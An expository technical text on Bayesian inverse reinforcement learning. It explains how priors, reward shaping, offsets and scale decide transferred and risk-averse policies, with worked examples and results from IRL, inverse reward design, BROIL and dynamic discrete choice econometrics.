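A third option is to choose, in each state, the action most likely to be optimal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule while its algorithm is still collecting demonstrations. In the example, the rule picks tea, and rescaling either hypothesis makes no difference. But it also ignores real differences in stakes, so it would accept a 10% chance of disaster for a trivial improvement. For the final policy, the goal is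 regret below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, since a high expected return may not be enough where mistakes are dangerous.

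## When the prior changes the policy in a new environment

Choi and Kim tested both of their summaries in the environment where the demonstrations took place. People often infer a reward to use it in a different environment, such as a house with different doors or a café with a longer menu. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour in the old environment can imply different best actions in the new one, and then only the prior determines which reward is more probable.

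### When any reward in the class will do

Let f be the function that turns a reward into observed behaviour, and g the function that turns a reward into the answer we want, such as the best policy in some environment. Skalse and colleagues give the condition under which ambiguity about the reward does no harm:

f(R') = f(R*) implies g(R') = g(R*)

Here R* is the true reward and R' is any reward that fits the data as well as R* does. In words, the answer to the question must be the same for every reward in the class.

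If the condition fails, two analysts with different priors may disagree about the best policy for ever.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β, the condition holds for the optimal policy in the original environment, because all rewards in a class rank the policies there in the same order. It also holds if an action is removed, because the ranking still determines the best remaining policy. With a perfect demonstrator, even removing an action can make the condition fail. For example, if someone always orders tea, we can't tell from their choices which drink they would want if the café ran out of it.

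### The option of serving nothing

Adding an action is riskier than removing one. Suppose the data have established that tea is better than coffee by d = 1, and an assistant can now also serve nothing, which is worth 0. Serving nothing is better than serving tea if tea's reward, r₁ = m + 0.5, is negative, which means the midpoint m is below −0.5. The person's earlier choices contain no information about m.

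Under independent Gaussian priors with mean 0, m has a standard deviation of σ/√2. Serving nothing is therefore better with probability N(−1/(σ√2)), where N is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table compares this prior with two others. Its last column gives the expected regret of the posterior-mean policy.

| Prior on each drink | Expected reward for tea | Probability that nothing beats tea | Posterior-mean policy | Expected regret |
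|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, σ = 1 | 0.5 | 24% | Tea | 0.10 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, σ = 3 | 0.5 | 41% | Tea | 0.62 |
| Gaussian, mean −1, σ = 1 | −0.5 | 76% | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Any prior on non-negative rewards | At least 1 | 0% | Tea | 0 |

If both drinks have prior mean μ, the posterior mean for tea is μ + 0.5, so the assistant serves nothing whenever μ is below −0.5. When tea and coffee were the only options, μ did not affect the policy, so an analyst had no reason to think carefully about it.

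Some new options don't have this effect. If the reward for a cup of half tea and half coffee is the average of the rewards for the two drinks, the mixture is worse than tea by 0.5 under every reward in the class. Raising the rewards for both drinks by the same amount raises the mixture's reward by that amount too, while the reward for serving nothing stays at 0.

In a problem with many steps, a new way to end the process is also an option worth 0. In the earlier example, a person prefers to stay in the kitchen rather than the hallway, with γ = 0.9. Suppose the kitchen gains a door to the outside, and nobody who leaves can return. Adding c to every reward raises the value of staying inside forever by 10c but leaves the value of going outside at 0. Under the Gaussian prior with σ = 1, the value of staying in the kitchen has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 5, even when we know the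 person's policy exactly, so going outside is better with probability 7%, or 31% if σ = 3.

### What shaping leaves behind when the dynamics change

The prior can also decide the policy when the actions stay the same but have different effects. Suppose the reward depends on the state and action. If R fits the demonstrations, so does

R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_old[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

where E_old is the average over next states under the old transition probabilities. Write E_new for the average under the new ones. Adding and subtracting γ E_new[Φ(s')] gives

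R'(s, a) = {R(s, a) + γ E_new[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)} + γ (E_old − E_new)[Φ(s')]

The part in braces is R with ordinary shaping for the new environment, which doesn't change how policies rank there. An agent that plans with R' therefore behaves as if its reward were R plus the last term. This term is zero if Φ is constant, or if the action leads to the same average Φ as in the original environment. Otherwise it can raise the reward of some actions relative to others, and we can't infer its size from the demonstrations because they don't determine Φ.

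Suppose the door from the hallway to the kitchen starts to stick, so that attempts to go through it succeed only half the time. If staying in the kitchen has reward 1 and everything else 0, the best policy is still to go to the kitchen and stay there. But the same demonstrations fit a reward that gives 0 for staying put, 9 for going to the kitchen and −10 for leaving it.

Since that reward depends on the action and not on its result, every push at the door now earns 9, even if the door doesn't open. Once in the hallway, the agent can expect a discounted total of 16.4 from pushing until it gets in. This more than makes up for the 10 it loses by leaving the kitchen, so it repeatedly leaves and returns. If the person wanted to be in the kitchen, the agent earns nothing by their standards, when it could have earned 10 by staying there.

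In this example, the leftover term is 0.45 × (Φ(kitchen) − Φ(hallway)), added to the reward for trying the door. The agent keeps leaving the kitchen if the difference in Φ is above 3.6, and never tries the door if it is below −10. With a Gaussian prior on the rewards, the difference has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.74σ. With σ = 1, either mistake is practically impossible. With σ = 3, the agent would repeatedly leave the kitchen under 6% of posterior samples. With σ = 10, it would do so under 32% of samples and never try the door under another 9%. The posterior-mean policy is right in all three cases, but an agent that planned with a single posterior sample would often make one of these mistakes when σ = 10.

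### Rewards that depend on the outcome

An analyst might try to avoid the problem by making the reward depend on the state that an action leads to. The agent would then receive a reward of 9 for going through the door only if it reached the kitchen. Potential shaping in this form, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities, because it uses the next state that actually occurs.

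If rewards depend on the next state, reward can also be moved between an action's possible outcomes, but this leaves the action's expected reward unchanged only under the old transition probabilities. In the demonstrations the door always opened when pushed, so they contain no evidence about the reward for pushing without getting in, and that reward comes entirely from the prior.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is much more general. For any target expected rewards for the state–action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some redistribution of the true reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and has exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. For example, if a fair coin decides the outcome of an action with an expected reward of 1, assigning −504 to heads and 506 to tails leaves that expected reward unchanged. If the coin in the new environment lands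 heads 60% of the time, the same assignment gives an expected reward of −100.

The theorem concerns which rewards the data rule out, but a prior can still make such extreme rewards very improbable. With independent Gaussian priors and σ = 1, the expected reward under the new coin has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.14. This standard deviation is small because of the assumed σ, and would be ten times as large with σ = 10. Skalse and colleagues write that if the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". In Bayesian IRL, that bias is mainly the prior.

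### A different attitude to the future

Shaping also uses the demonstrator's discount factor. If the new agent discounts by γ_new instead of γ_old, the same calculation leaves a term of (γ_old − γ_new) E[Φ(s')]. In the kitchen example, the original behaviour also fits a reward of 2 for staying in the kitchen, 10 for leaving it, 0 for staying in the hallway and −9 for going to the kitchen. An agent that plans with this reward stays in the kitchen when γ = 0.9, but leaves and never returns when γ = 0.5. With the simpler reward of 1 for staying in the kitchen, it would still stay when γ = 0.5. Under the Gaussian prior with σ = 3, rewards that make leaving optimal at γ = 0.5 have 13% of the posterior probability.

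A similar problem arises if the demonstrator's discounting isn't exponential. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Such people can change their minds partway through a plan. In one of the paper's examples, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has reward −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

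A second person enjoys buying the membership (1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). If both people make a new plan at each step without foreseeing a change of mind, they have the same Q-values as each other in both states, so a softmax predicts the same choices for them. But an adviser who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would tell the first person to exercise and the second to go home. The demonstrations therefore don't determine the best policy, even in the same environment. Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't identify the optimal policy for agents who discount non-exponentially.

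### How far a reward can travel

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an exact condition for transfer. It assumes that rewards depend on the state and action, and that demonstrators maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, such as the entropy of their policy. The rewards that explain the demonstrations all lead to the same behaviour in every nearby environment if and only if they differ from the true reward by a constant. When there is more than one state, an unrestricted class also contains rewards that differ from the true one by non-constant shaping. These explain the demonstrations too, but can lead to different behaviour after arbitrarily small changes to the environment.

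This test is strict because any difference in action probabilities counts as a failure. In the sticky-door example, a small difference in Φ changes how often a softmax agent tries the door but not which action is best.

The paper also considers demonstrators who must obey a limit. In a variant of one of its examples, a person would choose tea on 88% of mornings, but their doctor allows it on at most 75%. An observer who knows about the limit sees tea on exactly 75% of mornings and can conclude only that d is at least 1.1. If the doctor lifts the limit, the prediction depends on the prior, even though d fully determines the person's choices. With the usual Gaussian priors, the posterior mean of d is 1.9 for σ = 1 and 4.1 for σ = 3, which correspond to tea on 87% and 98% of mornings.

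*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state example in which transfer fails. The true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. In the original environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the demonstrator picks them at random. The reversed reward, −1 in the second state and 0 in the first, explains this behaviour equally well. In a new environment, one action keeps the agent in the second state and the other sends it to the first, from which it always returns. An agent with the reversed reward chooses to leave the second state. If it starts there and γ is 0.9, its discounted total of the true reward is 5.3, compared with 10 for an agent that stays, not counting the bonus for varied behaviour. A prior symmetric around zero gives the two rewards equal probability,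 and they remain equally probable however many demonstrations from the original environment are observed.

The paper also proves a limit on the loss when the new environment is close to the old one. If the inferred reward explains a single demonstrator perfectly, the loss is at most

2 D² sin²(θ) / η

Here η describes how strongly the bonus favours varied behaviour, and θ is the largest principal angle between the two environments' sets of shaping changes. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The bound is zero if both environments have the same shaping changes. In the sticky-door example, θ is about 12 degrees.

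D is the largest distance between any two rewards the analyst allows, so the prior's bounds or norms determine it. Allowing rewards twice as large loosens the guaranteed limit by a factor of four, and a Gaussian prior, which has no maximum reward, gives no limit. A small D is useful only if the true reward is among those allowed.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of features. For each environment, they calculate how strongly a change in the weights would affect the demonstrator's policy. Some changes have no effect, because they amount to shaping or alter only rewards for unreachable states. The inferred reward can fail in a new environment if one of these changes affects the policy there. With demonstrations from several environments, fewer changes leave every demonstrated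 policy unaffected, but the paper's guarantee for environments outside the available set still includes an error that more data can't remove.

These theorems compare rewards that explain the data equally well, without assigning them probabilities. The gridworld tests in the 2024 paper also don't compare priors; they transfer a single estimated reward. The highway experiment by Levine and colleagues comes closer to testing a prior, since their learned kernel helped most on new roads.

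### Which predictions survive a normalisation

Economists face the same difficulty with counterfactuals, where they use an estimated model to predict the effects of an untried policy. Their results apply here because the dynamic discrete choice model, which Kang connects to inverse reinforcement learning, has the same classes of equivalent rewards as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, examine firms that decide each period whether to be in a market. A firm pays an entry cost when it enters, pays a fixed cost while it operates and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Even if we know its revenue and variable costs, its decisions determine only two combinations of these three quantities:

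entry cost − scrap value

fixed cost + entry cost − γ × (expected scrap value next period)

Analysts usually set the fixed cost, the entry cost or the scrap value to zero and call this a normalisation. Suppose the true values are 1, 10 and 6 respectively, all constant over time, with γ = 0.9. The table shows the estimates under each normalisation. Its last column gives the cost of entering for one period and then leaving if the government has cut the entry cost by 25%.

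| Assumption | Fixed cost | Entry cost | Scrap value | Cost of a one-period stay after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true values) | 1 | 10 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Scrap value is 0 | 1.6 | 4 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Fixed cost is 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Entry cost is 0 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 5.6 |

Before the cut, a one-period stay costs 5.6 in every row, and all four rows predict the same decisions. They would still agree under a fixed subsidy of 2.5, which lowers the cost to 3.1 in every row. The percentage cut makes their predictions differ because its size depends on the estimated entry cost. With the fixed cost set to zero, the model predicts far too much entry and exit.

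Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove that the effect of a counterfactual change is identified if the change adds a known amount to the firm's costs or profits. But the effect of a change in how land prices evolve isn't identified if land prices affect all three costs. In their numerical example, a normalisation can reverse the sign of the predicted effect.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive a test for almost any counterfactual. Choose one action J as a reference, and let R_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state. All the rewards that explain the data satisfy

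R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

where F_a holds the transition probabilities for action a, and the observed choice probabilities determine b_a. The rewards R_J are free, so a prediction is identified exactly when it doesn't depend on them. If only the transition probabilities change, their test requires every matrix A_a to stay the same. This is equivalent to requiring that the old and new environments have the same shaping changes.

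| Change in the environment | Do all equivalent rewards predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Multiply all rewards by the same number | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states and other transitions unchanged | Yes |
| Add an action whose reward is a weighted average of existing ones | Yes |
| Add an action with a reward of its own, such as 0 | Generally no |
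| Change one action's reward by a percentage | Generally no |
| Give one group of people another group's rewards | Only in special cases |
| Change the transition probabilities | Generally no |

If the reward for tea falls by 0.1, the gap becomes 0.9 for every reward in the class d = 1. If it falls by 10% instead, the new gap depends on the original rewards. A person with rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for the other drink then has a gap of 0.9 and chooses tea on 71% of mornings, while a person with rewards of 5 and 4 has a gap of 0.5 and chooses tea on 62%.

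Kalouptsidi and colleagues also test a normalisation on real data about farmers in the United States, who choose each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. The researchers reject these zero costs using land sale prices, which provide separate evidence of how much owners value their fields. The original and corrected models predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, because that counterfactual is identified. But the two models predict changes in opposite directions when the cost of replanting rises, as it would under something like a fertiliser tax.

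More predictions can be identified if we assume a form for the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published counterfactuals about market volatility or long-run averages are identified under the reward formulas the analysts assumed, but not without them. Like the hard constraints discussed earlier, such a formula limits the possible rewards, and the predictions are reliable only if the formula is correct.

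A correct prediction of behaviour may not show whether people are better off. Suppose the rewards of both drinks double for someone with d = 1. Every reward in the class predicts that the person will then choose tea on 88% of mornings. But if both rewards were negative, doubling them makes the drinks worse. In the model with random daily shocks, the person gains if m is above −0.31 and loses if it is below. The Gaussian prior with σ = 1 gives a 67% probability of a gain, and more records of the person choosing between tea and coffee would not change that probability.

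## Risk-averse policies and their dependence on offset and scale

When an assistant could also serve nothing, the policy with the highest expected return was to serve tea, although there was a 24% chance that serving nothing was better. A planner who wants to avoid bad outcomes may prefer a more cautious policy, but has to compare how badly a policy does under different rewards. That comparison often depends on the offset and scale of each reward, which behaviour may not determine.

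### Planning for the bad cases

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The designer forgets about lava, which is absent from the training maps but which the robot may meet later. Any penalty for lava, even zero, would have produced the same behaviour on those maps. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, much as Bayesian IRL treats behaviour, so the reward for lava remains very uncertain in the posterior. Planning with the posterior mean ignores this uncertainty, as the follow-up paper *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) acknowledges about its own planner.

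The right amount of caution depends on the task. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a car that encounters an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot faces much less risk.

The most cautious planner looks at each policy's return under every sampled reward and picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. Less extreme planners use a risk measure. A navigation task from Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, shows how two common measures differ. A robot can take a shortcut through rough ground, where each step changes its reward by an unknown amount b:

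| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The mean of b is 5, so the shortcut is good on average. The value at risk (VaR) at the 90% level is the highest number that b reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 90%, which is 0. It would still be 0 if the worst value were −5 million instead of −500. CVaR is the average over the worst 10% of cases, which is −270. Finding the policy with the best VaR is also NP-hard, whereas CVaR leads to a convex problem. For a return X and a worst fraction 1 − α, it equals

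CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)]

In the example, the maximum is at σ = 0, where the value is 0 − 27/0.1 = −270. Brown, Niekum and Petrik's method, BROIL, maximises a mixture of the two goals, λ × (mean) + (1 − λ) × CVaR. Setting λ = 1 is equivalent to planning with the posterior mean, while λ = 0 optimises only for the worst cases.

A planner can also apply these measures to regret. Minimising worst-case regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret under any hypothesis is smallest.

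If the posterior is right and rewards are in the same meaningful units under every hypothesis, the posterior-mean policy does best on average, and a cautious policy gives up some of that return. Caution makes more sense if the posterior may be wrong, or if the reward function leaves out a reason the user has to avoid bad outcomes.

### An arbitrary offset for each hypothesis

Potential shaping changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same offset, −Φ(s₀). If the starting state is random, the average of Φ over starting states replaces Φ(s₀). Each hypothesis in a posterior can have its own Φ, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about it, so each hypothesis's offset comes from the within-class prior. The offsets can be large. In the kitchen example with a Gaussian prior and σ = 1, the value of staying in the kitchen had a standard deviation of 5 even when we knew the person's policy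 exactly, all of it due to the offset.

The next table has two equally probable hypotheses and two policies, A and B. Its last three columns show which policy each criterion selects.

| Change | Hypothesis 1: returns of A, B | Hypothesis 2: returns of A, B | Worst-case return | Mean return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | B | A | A |
| Subtract 5 under hypothesis 1 | −2, −4 | 0, 1 | A | A | A |
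| Multiply hypothesis 2 by ten | 3, 1 | 0, 10 | B | B | B |

Before shaping, the worst return is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the worst-case planner picks B. Shaping hypothesis 1 with Φ(s₀) = 5 lowers both of its returns by 5. The worst returns are now −2 for A and −4 for B, so the planner picks A. Shaping doesn't change how either hypothesis ranks the policies or what behaviour it predicts. The choice used to depend on the worst case under hypothesis 2 and now depends on hypothesis 1, only because the returns there are lower. Penalising spread causes the same reversal. The mean minus two standard deviations is −1.5 for A and 1 for B before shaping, and −3 for A and −6.5 for B afterwards.

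The mean return falls by 2.5 for both policies, so A still has the higher mean. Regret doesn't change, because the best policy's return shifts by the same amount as every other policy's. The largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B in both rows.

Scale, by contrast, can change the choice. Multiplying hypothesis 2 by ten raises B's mean from 1 to 5.5 but leaves A's at 1.5, so B now has the higher mean. Making hypothesis 2 ten times as probable relative to hypothesis 1 would have the same effect on this choice. A's largest regret rises to 10, so B also becomes the choice that minimises worst-case regret. If the agent can randomise, it minimises worst-case regret by picking A with probability 2/3 before the change and 1/6 after it.

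Dividing each regret by the hypothesis's range, the gap between its best and worst policies, removes both offset and scale. If A and B are the only policies, they then tie in every row, because each is the best under one hypothesis and the worst under the other. Adding a compromise policy C, which earns 2.5 under hypothesis 1 and 0.7 under hypothesis 2 before any change of offset or scale, breaks the tie. C's divided regrets are 0.25 and 0.3 in every row, so the criterion always selects it. Without the division, worst-case regret selects C in the first two rows but B in the third.

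Dividing by the range treats all stakes as equal. A hypothesis under which the worst mistake is a slightly weaker cup of tea matters as much as one under which the worst mistake is a poisoning. The range also depends on policies that nobody would choose. Adding a policy D that earns −97 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2 increases the range under hypothesis 1 from 2 to 100. B's normalized regret there then falls to 0.02, and B becomes the best choice.

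### When the offset changes the choice

Offset and scale don't matter if all hypotheses agree on the best policy. That policy then has the highest return under each of them, so it also has the highest minimum and the highest CVaR, and its regret is zero. A long record from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leads to this agreement in the demonstrator's own environment, but not in a new one, and a short record doesn't lead to it.

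The drinks example shows the effect of a short record. One of the two analysts from earlier has prior standard deviations of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, and the other has the two swapped. Any record of choices gives them the same posterior for the difference d. Suppose that after a few mornings this posterior is roughly normal, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.

| Analyst | Mean for tea | Mean for coffee | Worst 10% for tea | Worst 10% for coffee |
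|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sure about tea | 0.16 | −0.04 | −1.95 | −1.65 |
| Less sure about coffee | 0.04 | −0.16 | −1.57 | −2.27 |

Both analysts would serve tea if they used the posterior mean or minimised the CVaR of regret, which depends only on d. But if they maximised the CVaR of the return, the first would serve coffee and the second would serve tea. Here, analysts who agree on the probabilities of the classes will choose the same posterior-mean policy, but they may choose different risk-averse policies.

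### Reference points in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered the offset problem when they built their planner. It samples weight vectors from the posterior and looks for the trajectory whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. The reward is the weighted sum of the trajectory's features. They prove that adding a constant to the features of the training environment doesn't change the posterior. It doesn't change the posterior-mean plan either, but it can change the worst-case plan.

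Their example is a choice between two actions. If the designer shifts the features so that those of the second action are all zero, that action has zero reward under every weight vector. A worst-case planner then always takes it, unless the first action is better under every sampled vector. Since the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards "are not absolute, they are relative", and subtract the reward of some reference. They tested three:

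- The starting state. A robot that is very unsure about the rewards then tends to stay where it is.
- The average features seen in training. An unsure robot then tries to reproduce what it would have met there.
- All possible trajectories, through the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated rewards. This favours trajectories that do well compared with the alternatives under every weight vector.

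The training average worked best. The researchers suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation. None of the three references fixes the scale of the rewards.

They also compared taking the worst case over a whole trajectory with taking it separately at each step. The per-step version was substantially more reliable at avoiding lava. A likely reason is that each type of terrain can get its bad reward from a different sampled vector, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single vector that is bad for all of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both as ways to plan cautiously, along with comparison to baseline features.

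If rewards can take any form, however, the separate minimum depends on even more of the prior. For example, hypothesis 1 might give an undiscounted two-step trajectory rewards of 2 and then 0, while hypothesis 2 gives it 0 and then 2. The trajectory is worth 2 under both, but the per-step minima add up to 0. Shaping can move the reward under hypothesis 2 to the first step without changing any policy's return, and the minima then add up to 2.

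In the experiments, 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that planned with the inferred posterior reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 noisy sensor readings and the designer had fitted the reward directly to them. It did worse when the reward used the output of a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The same caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

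### The demonstrator as the reference point

BROIL has two forms. One applies the mixture of mean and CVaR to a policy's return. The other applies it to what Brown and colleagues call baseline regret, the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. Unlike ordinary regret, baseline regret is better when higher, and it is positive when the policy outperforms the demonstrator.

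Subtracting the demonstrator's return from the policy's return cancels the offset if both start from the same distribution of states. If their starting distributions differ, some of the offset remains. A demonstration that stops after T steps also leaves a term of γᵀΦ(s_T).

The two forms produced different policies in a small grid with white cells, red cells and an exit. In the single demonstration, the agent walked to the exit over white cells only. BROIL used 2,000 posterior samples, with the L2 norm of the weights fixed at 1 and CVaR taken over the worst 5%. At λ = 0, the return policy took a shortcut through a red cell, while the baseline-regret policy avoided red cells. As λ rose, the baseline-regret policy also began to take the shortcut.

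A simplified version shows why. Assume that there is no discounting, that the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red cell, and that the long route crosses five white cells. Two possible rewards are:

| Reward per cell | Shortcut | Long route | Shortcut minus long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| White −0.6, red −0.8 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| White −0.1, red −0.99 | −1.19 | −0.5 | −0.69 |

The worst return is −2.0 for the shortcut and −3.0 for the long route, so the return form selects the shortcut. If the demonstrator took the long route, the baseline-regret form selects the long route, because its baseline regret is zero under both rewards, while the shortcut could be 0.69 worse. Ordinary worst-case regret would also select the shortcut, because its largest regret is 0.69, compared with 1.0 for the long route. Baseline regret differs because it doesn't count a missed chance to beat the demonstrator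 as a loss.

The choice of baseline can decide the policy. In the table with policies A and B, a worst-case planner picks A if A is the baseline and B if B is the baseline, with or without the offset. The baseline always scores zero, so another policy can replace it only by doing better under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same preference for a default in their two-action example, but BROIL's default is a policy the demonstrator used. When λ is above zero, or CVaR averages over several hypotheses, an improvement under some hypotheses can make up for a loss under others.

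### Larger problems

BROIL solves a linear program, which took about two minutes for a grid of 3,600 states, but it needs a finite problem with known transition probabilities. PG-BROIL, a policy-gradient method from Javed and colleagues, removes this requirement. It runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward, and finds the tail of rewards under which the policy does worst. It then improves the policy, giving those rewards extra weight. With λ = 0.8 and the tail set at 5%, a reward in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

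An offset doesn't change the direction of improvement under any single hypothesis, but it can change which hypotheses are in the tail. Javed and colleagues derive a baseline-regret version, which changes only which hypotheses are in the tail, but their main experiments use returns.

In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track, and the reward is b times the cart's position, with b between −1 and 0.2. The cautious policy stays near the middle of the track, where the position is zero and so the reward is zero for every b. Measuring position from another point would change the reward for each b only by a constant. In episodes of fixed length, the best policy for each b would stay the same, but the cautious policy would move to the new zero.

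Offsets also make PG-BROIL's best-known result harder to interpret. A simulated robot learned from three pairs of ranked demonstrations to collect trash in a white area and keep out of the gray border. It collected 8.4 pieces per episode with PG-BROIL, compared with 1.6 with a policy trained on the posterior-mean reward from Bayesian REX. The mean reward gave roughly equal weight to being in the white area and picking up trash, and Javed and colleagues argue that this left the robot little incentive to collect trash.

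But if the robot is always in one of the two areas and every episode lasts 100 steps, adding the same amount to the weights for both areas adds the same constant to every return. The best policy for the mean reward would still be to stay in the white area and collect as much trash as possible. The poor result therefore suggests that training failed to find the best policy, not that the mean reward was wrong. Javed and colleagues suspect a similar training failure in another baseline.

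Their robot-arm experiment tests caution more clearly. No demonstration entered the region with uncertain reward, so its sampled weights ranged from −1 to 1. Policies trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode there, and PG-BROIL's policies spent 1.7. The two methods spent similar time at the target (94.5 and 102 steps, with large variation between episodes). The region's mean weight was positive, although it should be zero if the prior is symmetric and the demonstrations contain no evidence about the region. Caution therefore also protected the arm from what was probably a sampling error. The return form has a natural reference point here, because an arm that stays out of the region gets the same return whatever the region's weight is.

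### Bounds on regret

A designer may also want to know how bad an existing policy could be. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the VaR of regret, which does not depend on the offset, and fixes the scale by setting the L1 norm of the weights to 1. The method computes the policy's regret under each sampled reward, sorts the results, and reports a value slightly above the chosen percentile to allow for the limited number of samples. The paper's settings leave 495 samples, so the 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 478th smallest regret. The confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for a wrong prior.

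In 200 random grids, this bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound gave 142.59 and 47.53 for the same policies. The earlier bound was uninformative because regret in these grids cannot exceed 10, given one feature per cell, weights with an L1 norm of 1, and a γ of 0.9. The new bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of cases. However, the true weights were drawn from the prior, which is the most favourable condition for a Bayesian bound.

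The method also ranked three driving policies correctly from a single demonstration of safe driving. Its bounds were 0.85 for a policy that drove safely, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A bound based on the worst reward the norm allows, however improbable, ranked the safe policy last. It penalised that policy for preferring the right-hand lane, because time spent in each lane differed more from the demonstration than the number of collisions did.

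These numbers depend on the choice of norm. In the grids with eight features, fixing the L2 norm instead would multiply the regret by 2.8 under a reward that weights all features equally, but would not change it under a reward with only one feature. A different reward hypothesis could then have the highest regret.

### What caution gained with an accurate prior

Bajgar and colleagues tested risk-averse planning on their 100 random grids. They used three approximations to the posterior and planned for either the mean return or CVaR over the worst 10%. Returns are again scaled from 0 for random actions to 100 for the best policy. The last two columns show how every policy scores on samples from ValueWalk, the most accurate of the three methods.

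| Posterior | Planned for | True return | Mean over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| True reward | Its best policy | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

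With ValueWalk, the risk-averse policy improved the worst cases by 2.2 points and lowered the mean return by 4.4. With QVIRL, it improved the worst cases by 0.7 points and lowered the mean by 16.8, probably because QVIRL's approximation is less accurate in the tail, as Bajgar and colleagues suggest. Both improvements are small compared with the standard errors of two to four points. The improvement was far larger with AVRIL, and its true return rose by 59 points, but it still performed much worse than the other two methods.

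Apparent risk can be misleading. In the last row, the policy that is best under the true reward averages −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases because it doesn't avoid states that the demonstrations leave uncertain.

These tests measure CVaR on returns without a baseline, so offsets can affect the results. But since the prior matches the distribution of the true rewards, the offsets also come from the right distribution. The tests don't show how the risk-averse policies would perform if the prior were wrong.

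### When zero means something

Subtracting a baseline discards useful information if the zero point is real. Suppose the returns in the first row of the table with policies A and B are a firm's profits, and the firm must also pay a rent of 3.5 if hypothesis 2 is true. Under that hypothesis, A loses 3.5 and B loses 2.5, so a firm with reserves of 3 would survive with B but go bankrupt with A. Worst-case return selects B, but worst-case regret selects A because subtracting the baseline cancels the rent.

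In Brown, Niekum and Petrik's factory example, costs are amounts of money, so zero means spending nothing under every hypothesis, and the return form of BROIL is appropriate. A machine passes through four stages of wear, and at each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. The policy with the lowest expected cost never replaces anything. With λ = 0 and CVaR over the worst 1%, BROIL's policy sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always replaces them in the fourth.

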